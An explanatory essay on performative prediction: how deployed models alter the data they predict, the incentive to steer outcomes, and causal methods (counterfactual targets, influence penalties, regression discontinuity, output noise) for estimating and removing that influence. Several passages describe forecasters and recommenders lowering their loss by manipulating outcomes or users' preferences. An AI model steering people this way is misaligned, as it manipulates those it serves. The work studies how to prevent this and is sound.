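# Estimating how a deployed model changes its own data, and why removing that influence depends on the estimate

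## How a deployed model changes its own data, and what removing that influence requires

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. When a model is deployed, people act on its outputs, and the data collected afterwards differ from what they would have been without it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, date the subject in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the concern back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong.

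A deployed model's prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. When a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital cases. A forecast that a patient will be readmitted prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, while a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. Chatbots are also affected, because users write different prompts for different models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a platform can rank two language models in the wrong order if it compares them only on prompts that users wrote for the old model.

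Influence of this kind is sometimes intended, as with the readmission forecast. It becomes a problem when the learner's training objective rewards it. A learner penalized for its errors on data it has changed can reduce those errors by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the second possibility for systems that maximize long-run engagement, which gain by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. That gain is an influence incentive, and a cut is any change to the training objective meant to remove it. Most proposed cuts need an estimate of how much the model changes its data.

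### A coin that responds to its forecast

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. A forecaster publishes a number θ between 0 and 1 as the chance that a coin will land heads, and the coin responds to the number. With both free coefficients of their example set to 0.1, the chance of heads is

$$p(\theta) = 0.5 + 0.1\,\theta + 0.1\,\theta^2.$$

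Without influence, the coin is fair. It also happens to be fair when the published forecast is zero. After the flip, the forecaster's loss is (z − θ)², where z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

The performative effect is the causal effect of deploying a model, or publishing its outputs, on the data people later observe. For the coin, it is p(θ) − 0.5, the extra chance of heads. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. For the coin, this is the distribution of flips in which heads has probability p(θ). The performative risk PR(θ) is the model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces.

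The coin's performative risk splits into pieces that show the incentive directly. The expected squared error of any forecast equals the coin's variance plus the square of the forecast's miss, and the variance p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². So

$$PR(\theta) = 0.25 - \big(p(\theta) - 0.5\big)^2 + \big(\theta - p(\theta)\big)^2.$$

The last term is ordinary inaccuracy. The middle term rewards the forecaster for biasing the coin, because a flip is easier to predict the further the chance of heads is from one half.

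Suppose the forecaster now retrains, as most operators of deployed models do when data shift. She publishes 0.5 and sees heads 57.5% of the time. She refits to 0.575, then to 0.591, then to 0.594, and settles at about 0.595, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. This is a stable point, meaning that the model is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. At least one such point had to exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell an argument that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon made in the 1950s, that a continuous response curve running from one side of the unit square to the other must cross the diagonal on which outcome equals forecast. That argument doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach a stable point, but it will if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error, a response of less than 1 per unit of forecast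 is sufficient, and the coin's chance of heads moves by at most 0.3.

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. For the coin it lies elsewhere, at about 0.634.

| Published forecast | Chance of heads once published | Miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (the chance without influence) | 0.575 | 0.075 | 0.2500 |
| 0.595 (stable point) | 0.595 | 0 | 0.2410 |
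| 0.634 (performative optimum) | 0.604 | 0.030 | 0.2402 |

At the optimum, the forecaster overstates the chance of heads by three percentage points and scores better as a result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reach a low performative risk: learning, which fits the data as they stand, and steering, which makes the data easier to predict. Moving from 0.595 to 0.634 raises the risk by about 0.0015 because it fits the coin as it stood less well, but steering lowers the risk by about 0.0023 by changing the coin.

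These sums are tiny because the coin responds weakly, but the pattern is general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster with no influence does best only by reporting honest beliefs. They show that for every such rule, there is a world in which exactly one forecast is self-confirming, meaning that it matches the distribution it brings about, but a different forecast scores best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, at least among forecasts that give every outcome some chance. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly drawn linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 (in Euclidean distance) from the distribution it brought about.

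Much of the literature still treats the optimum as the goal, with some reason. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which retraining to convergence leads to the only stable point, which has the highest performative risk of any available model. But a low performative risk is poor evidence that a model predicts well, since the model may have lowered its risk by changing the data. The optimum is also much harder to recognize than a stable point. One can check a stable point by refitting on current data and seeing whether the model changes, but Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking an optimum requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

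### The influence term

In practice a learner usually follows a gradient, and the incentive occupies an identifiable part of it. Write p_θ(z) for the probability of outcome z under D(θ). Performative risk is the sum, or integral, of ℓ(z;θ) p_θ(z) over all outcomes, where ℓ is the loss. The parameters θ occur in both factors, so the product rule gives two parts:

$$\nabla PR(\theta) = \int \nabla \ell(z;\theta)\, p_\theta(z)\, dz \;+\; \int \ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla p_\theta(z)\, dz.$$

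Because ∇p_θ equals p_θ ∇log p_θ, both parts are averages over the data that the deployed model meets:

$$\nabla PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(z;\theta)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) build an algorithm on this split in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. The first expectation is the gradient of ordinary supervised learning, which treats the data as fixed. The second is the influence term, which arises because the data distribution changes with θ. More recently, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same division but calls the terms the "standard risk gradient" and the "indirect effect through the distribution shift".

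For the coin, the ordinary part of the gradient is 2(θ − p(θ)) and the influence term is (0.1 + 0.2θ)(1 − 2θ). Retraining stops at the stable point because the ordinary part is zero there. The influence term is about −0.042 at that point, so a learner that follows the whole gradient keeps raising its forecast until it reaches 0.634, where the ordinary part (0.061) and the influence term (−0.061) cancel.

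A record of past flips is enough to estimate the ordinary part. The influence term also contains the slope 0.1 + 0.2θ, the rate at which the chance changes with the forecast, which can't be estimated from flips at a single forecast, however many there are. Izzo and colleagues estimate the slope by comparing successive deployments. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) deploys nearby models and takes differences. Both methods follow the influence term because they aim to find the optimum. Someone who wants to remove the incentive may need much the same information.

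### Cuts, and what each requires

The easiest way to remove the influence is to drop the influence term. The learner takes its data as given, fits them, and redeploys, without crediting a model for the data it caused. Ordinary retraining already works this way and needs no estimate of the effect. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as choosing the forecast while holding the outcome distribution fixed, and show that repeating it leads to self-confirming forecasts.

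Keeping the term out takes care. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a training requirement called consequence-invariance, which says that the real-world effects of a predictor's outputs must not influence which predictor is selected. This rules out reinforcement learning on those effects. It also rules out choosing among saved versions of a model by their error after deployment, which looks like routine quality control. In the coin example, that practice would favour the version nearest 0.634, even if nobody had estimated a slope or intended this result.

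Even done properly, this cut leaves the forecaster at 0.595 rather than 0.5, because it removes her reward for influence but not the influence itself. That hardly matters with the coin, but it would in an example from Oesterheld and colleagues. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and their response to the forecast makes 10%, 60% and 90% all self-confirming. Retraining moves a forecast that starts just below 60% down to 10%, and one that starts just above 60% up to 90%. Both end points are honest, and the learner had nothing to gain by moving the outcome in either case, yet at 90% the bank very probably fails. The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the choice among such points to a separate component with explicit, audited criteria, which seems right, since the choice has to be made somewhere.

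A counterfactual target goes further by training the model on what would have happened under a default output or no output. In the coin example, this target is 0.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked this out for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer automatically. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. Its best policy is therefore to report the expected value given that nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same arrangement as two copies of the world, with the reward attached to the copy in which the answer went unread, so the answer has no causal path to the reward through the actual world.

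Removing this influence makes published forecasts less accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. An unread forecast had no effect on a company's profit, but a published one changed it to 70% of its undisturbed value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but could not on published ones, because a company due to earn 6 earned 7.8 once the correct counterfactual forecast of 6 was published. Similarly, when the coin forecaster publishes 0.5, the chance moves to 0.575, and her error is larger than at the performative optimum.

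If the designer can occasionally withhold outputs, the withheld cases supply the target. Otherwise the learner has to reconstruct it by subtracting the effect from the chance it observes under its published forecast, which gives 0.575 − 0.075 = 0.5. It therefore needs to know the level of the effect at that forecast. A related approach is to change what is forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses forecasts of an outcome given the action that people take, such as the chance of default at a stated interest rate. The bank's later choice of rate can't invalidate such a forecast. The approach fails if the forecast also affects the outcome in some other way. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues point to customers who rearrange their finances because they know the model exists.

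An influence penalty keeps the performative risk and adds a term that grows with the estimated size of the model's effect. For the coin, adding (p(θ) − 0.5)² cancels the middle term of the risk and leaves 0.25 + (θ − p(θ))². This is smallest at θ = 0.595, the point that retraining reached without any estimate. A heavier penalty lowers the forecast further but doesn't make it more accurate. With enough weight on the penalty, the forecaster publishes a number close to zero, because a forecast of zero doesn't change the coin's probability.

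Carroll and colleagues develop the penalty for recommender systems, where designers have better defaults to choose from. They penalize a recommender for moving preferences away from "safe shifts", such as the way tastes would drift if users saw random recommendations. To do that before deploying a recommender, they need to know how users would respond to it, so they train a model of user behaviour on past interactions. This is an effect model, the learner's own model of its performative effect. A penalty relies on it for every option under consideration, including outputs unlike any in the past data.

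Sometimes the designer objects to only part of the influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Users' preferences are the standard example. They train the agent on an objective that ignores whatever its actions achieve through that state, which requires knowing the effect along one causal path. Suppose the coin's 0.1θ came from a channel the designer accepts and the 0.1θ² from one the designer doesn't. At the stable point, the first contributes about 0.059 and the second about 0.035, but a forecaster who knows only the total of 0.095 cannot work out how much came from each.

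### What it means to know the effect

The level, the size and the path are all causal quantities, so observing that high forecasts go with many heads is not enough to determine any of them. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Interventions are usually written with do(·), so E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)] is the expected outcome for a person with features x when someone sets the prediction to ŷ. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) aim to learn this quantity in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, because knowing it lets one work out how people would fare under a new model before deploying it.

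A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a particular model output, whether or not it received that output. A borrower has one potential outcome under a low risk score and another under a high one. The performative effect on that borrower is the difference between the two, but the bank sees only the outcome under the score the borrower received.

A causal quantity is identified when the available data and stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If it is not identified, collecting more of the same data won't help, because even an unlimited amount would not determine it. For example, if a forecaster has only ever published a 0.595 probability of heads and has seen heads 59.5% of the time, her record fits a coin whose bias depends on her forecast just as well as one that was minted biased and is unaffected by it. Her counterfactual target would be 0.5 in the first case and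 0.595 in the second.

Overlap means that similar cases received different outputs, which lets us separate the effect of the output from the effect of the features. For example, the bank could compare two borrowers with the same income and history but different scores. Many deployed models never produce such pairs, because the score is a fixed function of the recorded features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when a deterministic model was deployed while the data were collected, the data do not in general identify the effect of its predictions, even if the bank stored every prediction.

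On this account, a learner can remove its influence on its data only as accurately as it can estimate that influence. This claim depends on three premises, some much more secure than others.

1. The cut takes the effect, or something computed from it, as an input. This holds for influence penalties, for path-specific objectives, and for counterfactual targets wherever nobody can actually withhold the output. It is false for dropping the influence term, which removes the incentive with no estimate at all and leaves the influence standing.
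2. The data that a learner ordinarily has do not settle the effect. *Algometrics* (2026) proves a clean case for forecasts that traders act on: data from a period when nobody acted on the forecast look the same whatever the strength of the feedback, so they cannot determine the forecast's risk once deployed. A learner that varies its outputs at random is better placed. So, perhaps, is one with a sound theory of how people respond, although a simplified theory can stay wrong however much data the learner collects.
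3. A wrong estimate leaves a wrong incentive. The whole claim turns on this premise, and nothing in the definitions guarantees it. An estimate might be badly off and still rank the learner's options in the right order, in which case the error would do no harm.

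## When recorded data can and cannot reveal the effect

Estimating a deployed model's influence on its data usually starts with the data already collected. Some of it comes from before deployment, when nobody acted on the model's outputs, and the rest comes from afterwards, when people did.

### Records from before deployment

The proof in *Algometrics* that a pre-deployment record can't settle the effect rests on a small market model. Let H be the market's history, A the trade that follows from a forecast, and Y the next price change. Then

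$$Y = \mu(H) + \beta A + \varepsilon,$$

where μ(H) is the price change to expect if nobody trades on the forecast, ε is noise that averages zero, and β is the effect of one unit of trading. While the forecaster only watches, A is zero and the term βA disappears. Every value of β therefore produces exactly the same record.

Those values lead to different losses once trading starts. Suppose the forecaster predicts f(H) and trades an amount π(H). Its expected squared error is then

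$$R_\beta(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mu-\varepsilon)^2\big] - 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi\,(f-\mu)\big] + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^2\big].$$

If the forecaster trades at all, E[π²] is positive, so the loss is quadratic in β and varies with it. The same forecaster can therefore have different losses in two markets with identical records. If it predicted the undisturbed market as well as possible, so that f = μ, the middle term is zero and trading adds β²E[π²] to the loss, which could be zero or very large depending on β.

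Ranking two forecasters on recorded data can also give the wrong order. Suppose the undisturbed price change is H + ε, where H is now a signal with mean zero and variance one. A bold forecaster predicts H and a cautious one predicts 0.25H. Traders who act on a forecast push the price against it, so for a forecast cH the price change becomes H − kcH + ε, where k is the strength of the price impact multiplied by the share of the market that adopts the forecast. The loss above unavoidable noise is (c(1 + k) − 1)².

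| Impact times adoption (k) | Loss above noise, bold forecast | Loss above noise, cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the historical record) | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.35 | 1.82 | 0.17 |

When k is above 0.6, the cautious forecaster does better, even though the bold one does better in every backtest. *Algometrics* links this pattern to real episodes, such as published trading signals that lose their power once investors know about them, and August 2007, when many quantitative funds with similar strategies lost money together. The model is only illustrative and doesn't estimate k for any actual market.

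Pre-deployment data can be good enough when the model has little influence. The same paper bounds the gap between recorded and deployed loss by L·E[κ(H)|π(H)|], where κ limits how far one unit of trading can shift the outcome and L limits how steeply the loss responds to the outcome. A small fund can therefore trust its backtests even if its model is very complex, but backtests of a simple model that directs a lot of money may be unreliable. Because κ is itself a limit on the effect, the fund can't get it from the recorded data and has to justify it on other grounds, such as the fund's size relative to the market.

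Recorded data are more useful for a counterfactual target. Records from before deployment identify μ(H), the expected outcome when nobody acts on a forecast, which is what such a target represents. A learner that trains only on these records never needs β. However, no new ones arrive once the model is live, and they can become outdated because the market may change for reasons unrelated to the model. An influence penalty, by contrast, needs β from the start.

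### Records from a deployed model

Data recorded after deployment mix the model's effect with everything else that determines the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study a fairly simple version of the problem. In their model, a prediction affects only the person it concerns, acts only through its value, and changes only that person's outcome, not features such as income and credit history.

Even then, the relationship between features and outcomes depends on which model was live:

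$$P(Y \mid X) = \int P(Y \mid X, \hat Y)\, P(\hat Y \mid X)\, d\hat Y.$$

The deployed model determines the last factor. If the bank replaces the model, the link between a borrower's features and the chance of default changes, even though borrowers respond to any given score as before.

Suppose the outcome is g(X) + βŶ plus noise, and an analyst learns to predict it from features alone while the old model is live. After the bank switches models, the analyst's rule will be wrong for each borrower by β times the change in that borrower's prediction. Let d² be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. For a loss whose curvature lies between m and M, the added loss ΔR satisfies

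$$\frac{m}{2}\,\beta^2 d^2 \;\le\; \Delta R \;\le\; \frac{M}{2}\,\beta^2 d^2.$$

For squared error, both bounds equal β²d². If β is 0.5 and the new model lowers every borrower's predicted risk by 20 percentage points, the old rule overstates every risk by 10 points. The added loss is zero only if predictions have no effect or the new model repeats the old one's predictions. A stable point can look reassuring partly because retraining hardly changes the predictions there, so an analyst who ignores the effect sees no error from ignoring it.

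To do better, the analyst needs to know which prediction each borrower received, because the prediction is the treatment whose effect she wants to estimate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore urge operators to log predictions alongside features and outcomes, and point out that benchmark datasets rarely include predictions.

Logged data alone cannot reveal how predictions affect outcomes if the deployed model f is deterministic. Let M(x, ŷ) be the true expected outcome for a person with features x who receives prediction ŷ, and define a second function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), which ignores ŷ. Every logged prediction equals f(x), so M and h agree on every row, yet under h predictions have no effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider this an important practical obstacle to learning from observational data. To rule out h, the analyst needs either rows in which people with the same features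 received different predictions or an assumption that h violates.

### Noise, excess complexity and thresholds

Random predictions supply the missing rows. If the bank adds noise to its scores, the record identifies outcomes under any new model whose prediction for each borrower is one the noise could have produced. Bounded noise therefore covers only models close to the old one. Laplace noise, which some operators already add to protect privacy, can take any value, so in principle the record covers every future model. In practice, even unbounded noise rarely produces large deviations. In simulations, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the error and variance of the estimates grew as the new model's predictions moved away from the old one's.

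Getting permission to add noise can be difficult. Random credit scores would mean random interest rates, which lending rules do not allow. Randomness elsewhere in the process can sometimes be used instead. If a score has an effect only through a yes-or-no loan decision, randomness in that decision is enough. Once outputs vary at random, estimating β becomes an ordinary statistical problem.

A deterministic model can also reveal its effect if its predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the true relationship between features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome αx + βŷ, in which both coefficients are unknown, and a deployed model f(x) = γx² + ξx. An analyst who knows that the outcome is linear in x and ŷ fits α′x + β′ŷ. To match the record, her coefficients must satisfy

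$$\alpha' + \beta'\xi = \alpha + \beta\xi, \qquad \beta'\gamma = \beta\gamma.$$

If γ is not zero, the second equation gives β′ = β, and the first then gives α′ = α. Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and f(x) = x² + 2x. The recorded outcomes then follow 2x + 0.5x². Features directly affect outcomes only linearly, so the x² term must come from the prediction, and its coefficient gives β = 0.5. If the deployed model were f(x) = 2x instead, the outcomes would follow 2x, and any β′ would fit as long as α′ = 2 − 2β′.

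The general result requires the prediction's effect to be linear and separate from the features' effect. It also requires the analyst to know a family of functions that contains the true direct relationship but not the deployed model. Suppose instead that predictions had no effect and the direct relationship was 2x + 0.5x². The recorded data would be the same, and an analyst who assumed a linear relationship would still report β = 0.5. Because the error comes from misspecification, more data would only make her more confident in the wrong estimate.

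Good models also tend to lack the required excess complexity. A bank trains its model to predict defaults, so the model's predictions usually curve where the default rate does. At a stable point the match can be exact. If the outcome is g(x) + βŷ and the model correctly predicts the outcome it helps bring about, then f(x) = g(x) + βf(x), so f(x) = g(x)/(1 − β). The deployed model is then a multiple of the direct relationship g, and the method fails. It works best for a model that overfits or was trained for a different purpose.

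Cutoffs can also reveal the effect. Many systems publish a category instead of a number, so everyone on the same side of a cutoff receives the same label. Within a category, the prediction is constant, so outcomes vary only with features. At the cutoff, features change gradually but the label jumps, so a jump in outcomes must come from the label. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this identifies the effect for everyone if features vary continuously, their direct influence is smooth, and the effects of features and label add together.

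The last condition matters most, since it means that a "high risk" label changes the outcome by the same amount for a borrower at the cutoff as for one far beyond it. Without it, the jump gives the effect only for borrowers near the cutoff. Smoothness can also fail, for example if a regulation takes effect at the same score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using estimates from recorded data only for modest changes to a deployed model, one step at a time, because conclusions about distant models depend more on assumptions than on data.

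### A test on census records

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on 195,665 Californian records from a census income dataset. They kept the real features but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true effect. Each outcome was s(x) + βŷ plus noise, where s(x) is a linear score fitted to actual incomes. The predictions came from the deployed model in the training data and from a very different model, trained on shuffled incomes, in the test data.

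In the first experiment, the deployed model was deterministic and linear, so its predictions ŷ nearly equalled s(x). A learner trained on both features and predictions settled on (1 + β)ŷ, which attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When the test model published a new prediction ŷ′, the learner's error was ŷ′ − s(x). This error doesn't depend on the true effect β, so it was just as large when predictions had no effect. A learner trained only on features settled on (1 + β)s(x), and its error was β(s(x) − ŷ′). Adding the prediction as a feature therefore made the error larger for any β below 1.

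The researchers then changed the deployed model in three ways: adding Gaussian noise to its predictions, giving it squared features, and rounding its output to four values. With each change, the learner that saw predictions did as well on the test data as one trained on such data, and even a small amount of noise was enough. These results confirm the mathematics and show that ordinary regression can use it with a moderate amount of data. But the simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, so the experiment provides no evidence that real incomes or defaults satisfy them.

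Real populations often break the assumption that people respond only to their own predictions. Suppose a person's outcome also depends, with strength δ, on the average prediction among their neighbours. If neighbours are alike and receive similar predictions, a regression on recorded data returns β + δ, which is the full effect of replacing the model for everyone. An experiment that changed one person's prediction would return only β. Recorded data can therefore predict the effect of a new deployment better than an individual experiment can. This advantage disappears if the bank adds independent noise to each person's score, because neighbours' predictions then no longer move together.

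### Shocks to what people consume

Recommender systems make overlap harder to achieve, because each week's recommendations depend on what users watched before, which depended on earlier recommendations. To compare similar users, an analyst might have to match them on their whole history, and hardly any two histories are the same. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the passage of time to avoid this problem. They aim to estimate the "steerability of consumption", which is how much average consumption would change in the next period if the platform took action u′ instead of u.

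Let x_t be what a user consumes in week t and u_t what the platform recommends. Cheng and colleagues assume that

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1}).$$

The function g contains the effect of interest. The term ξ_t is an outside shock, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that leads viewers to videos about cryptocurrency. The platform's action can be a deterministic function of its inputs.

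Identifying the effect requires shocks in two consecutive weeks. The first shock changes what users watch, the platform responds, and part of that response carries over into the next week's recommendations through r. The second shock changes what users watch that week, independently of the first. As a result, users who watched the same things in the second week received different recommendations, and the analyst can compare what they watched in the third. With only one shock, each level of viewing may occur with only one recommendation, in which case overlap fails. One shock can be enough if the system is linear and the analyst observes a longer history.

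The platform must respond to consumption strongly enough for shocks to show up in its actions, and it must have some memory. If r were constant, this week's viewing would fully determine this week's recommendations, and no number of shocks would reveal the effect. An auditor who knows the platform's design can check both conditions, which is an advantage over assumptions that nobody can verify.

The assumptions about users are harder to check. Shocks must be independent from week to week, so a news story that holds attention for two weeks violates this assumption. More seriously, recommendations from two weeks ago must affect users now only through what the analyst has recorded since. The method gets its variation from those older recommendations, so if they also change users' habits directly, the estimate mixes their effect with that of the recent ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest recording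 long-term interests as part of x_t, which may work for click habits. It is less promising for gradual changes in preferences, which are often the influence a designer wants to remove, because someone would first have to measure the preferences.

Cheng and colleagues ran a practical test on American avocado sales data from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action and quantity sold as consumption. They classified price and demand as high or low, then matched periods on their recent demand. When they matched on one or three past periods, every demand history had occurred with both high and low prices. With five periods, 5 of the 31 histories never occurred with a high price. With nine, 73 of 145 never did, and those 73 made up about 26% of the data.

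So a short memory preserves overlap, but avocado buyers may not have short memories. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the short-memory assumption still models reality accurately. However, their check for bias compares estimates that use the same length of history, so it can't detect an influence from further back. The estimates for one and three periods nearly agree, which is somewhat reassuring. In both, high prices go with sales about 15% lower.

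### Recording what people do with a prediction

A prediction often changes the outcome because somebody acts on it, as when a doctor treats a patient whom a model flags as high risk. If a hospital has outcomes for similar patients from before and after deployment, and nothing else changed in between, it can estimate the effect by comparing them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, prove that features and outcomes from only one of these settings don't identify outcomes in the other.

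Their solution is to record the action as well. Let Z be the treatment, together with anything else that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If patients with the same X and Z have the same expected outcome whether or not the system is live, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \text{system off}] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z, \text{system on}]\; dP(Z \mid X, \text{system off}).$$

The hospital uses data from its existing patients to learn how outcomes depend on treatment, finds out which treatments doctors would choose without the system, and averages the expected outcomes over those treatments. Boeken and colleagues call X and Z together a domain pivot. To find out what doctors would choose without the system, the hospital can ask a doctor for an intended treatment before showing the prediction. To evaluate a system before deployment, the hospital can show the prediction to one doctor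 and record that doctor's choice, while a second doctor who hasn't seen the prediction treats the patient.

This gives the hospital a counterfactual target without turning the system off, which matters because ordinary retraining can fail badly here. Boeken and colleagues simulate an alarm that leads doctors to treat every high-risk patient successfully. The rate of bad outcomes falls from about a half to about 3%. A model retrained on those data predicts that such patients are safe and stops raising alarms, so doctors stop treating them and the rate rises again by about 47 percentage points. Another round of retraining would bring the alarms back. Dropping the influence term removes the incentive to manipulate, but in this example it also produces a model that repeatedly fails to account for the treatment that kept patients well.

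The correction still needs overlap, but in treatments instead of predictions. The hospital must have left some high-risk patients untreated to estimate what happens to such patients without treatment. The simulated example doesn't meet this condition, because every patient above the threshold receives treatment while the system is on. The estimate for those patients therefore depends on extending a curve fitted to lower-risk patients.

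Real doctors don't obey every alarm, so their records probably include some untreated high-risk patients, who provide overlap. But a doctor who overrides an alarm usually has a reason, such as how ill the patient looks, and that reason may also affect the outcome. If it does and the hospital doesn't record it, the comparison is confounded. Doctors' stated intentions may also be unreliable, since a doctor may choose differently when the answer has no consequences. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the data they need may be hard to get and advise caution in relying on an estimated model.

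### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

The threshold method has been tried on a large scale in Wisconsin's public schools. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the system's warnings helped. A useful warning should become less accurate, because it prompts help that keeps the student in school.

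About 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a moderate-risk label and under 70% of those with a high-risk label. These differences are a poor guide to the labels' effect, because the system gave the high-risk label to students who were already less likely to graduate.

To isolate the label's effect, Perdomo and colleagues used the department's rule for assigning it. For most students, the system calculated an upper and a lower figure about 0.03 on either side of the predicted chance of graduating. It labelled students high risk if the upper figure was below 0.785, low risk if the lower figure was above 0.785, and moderate risk if 0.785 fell between the two. Students just above and just below a cutoff should be nearly alike except for their label, so the researchers compared students within 0.01 of each cutoff. They fitted a straight line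 on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates suggest that the warnings helped, but neither rules out no effect. The comparison between moderate and high risk used fewer than 1% of the roughly 215,000 students in the four cohorts. Identification guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, and even a statewide system had too few students near this cutoff for a precise estimate. For high-risk students near the cutoff, the best estimate of the counterfactual target is their observed graduation rate minus 4.8 points, but the data are also compatible with subtracting more than 11 points or adding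 2.

Perdomo and colleagues' central assumption is that, for any given label, the expected graduation rate changes smoothly with the score around the cutoff. This seems reasonable here because schools didn't calculate the scores, so they had little opportunity to move particular students across the cutoff. Interference between students is a bigger worry. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, and a counsellor who spends an hour with a student just below the cutoff may have an hour less for a student just above it. Part of the gap could then come from help moved from one student to another, so the gap could overstate what the labels did for students as a whole.

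The estimate also applies only to students whose predicted chance of graduating was about 0.755, where the label changes from moderate to high. A student with a score of 0.3 probably needs different help and may respond differently to it, so applying the 4.8-point estimate to that student requires the additivity assumption, which is hard to believe here. The comparison does not show what would have happened without the system, because students on both sides of the cutoff attended schools that could see the scores.

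A record of what schools did for each student might have supported broader conclusions, along the lines that Boeken and colleagues propose. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically collected data on the help students received.

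## Measuring the effect by randomly perturbing the model's outputs

An operator whose records lack variation in the model's outputs can create some by adding a small random number to each prediction before publishing it. The number doesn't depend on anything about the case, so any later difference that correlates with it must be an effect of publication. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) turned this idea into a procedure for systems already in use.

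Their example is a search engine with a classifier that scores whether a result is news, partly from how often users click on it. If the engine features high-scoring results, more users click on them, which raises their next scores. An engineer who knew every route from scores to clicks could switch those routes off for a while and compare the results. But in a large company many other systems use the scores as inputs, so nobody has a full list of the routes, and it may be unclear what those systems should do without the scores. Engineers can add noise to the scores without knowing the routes or switching anything off.

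### Noise as a small experiment

Let ŷₜ be today's prediction for a case and ŷₜ₊₁ tomorrow's. Write ŷₜ₊₁[∅] for what tomorrow's prediction would be if the model published nothing today. In the simplest version, publishing a prediction y raises tomorrow's by βy. The operator draws noise ν, publishes ŷₜ + ν and keeps a record of ν. Then

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \hat y_{t+1}[\varnothing] + \beta\,\hat y_t + \beta\,\nu.$$

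The operator drew ν at random, so it is independent of the first two terms, and regressing tomorrow's predictions on ν estimates β. Regressing them on ŷₜ would not estimate β, because today's and tomorrow's predictions for the same case are strongly correlated even without feedback.

With n independent cases, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{natural}}}{\sigma_\nu\,\sqrt{n}},$$

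where σ_natural is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions without the noise and σ_ν is that of the noise. If these are 1 and 0.05, a standard error of 0.05 needs √n = 400, or 160,000 cases. Halving the noise would quadruple that number.

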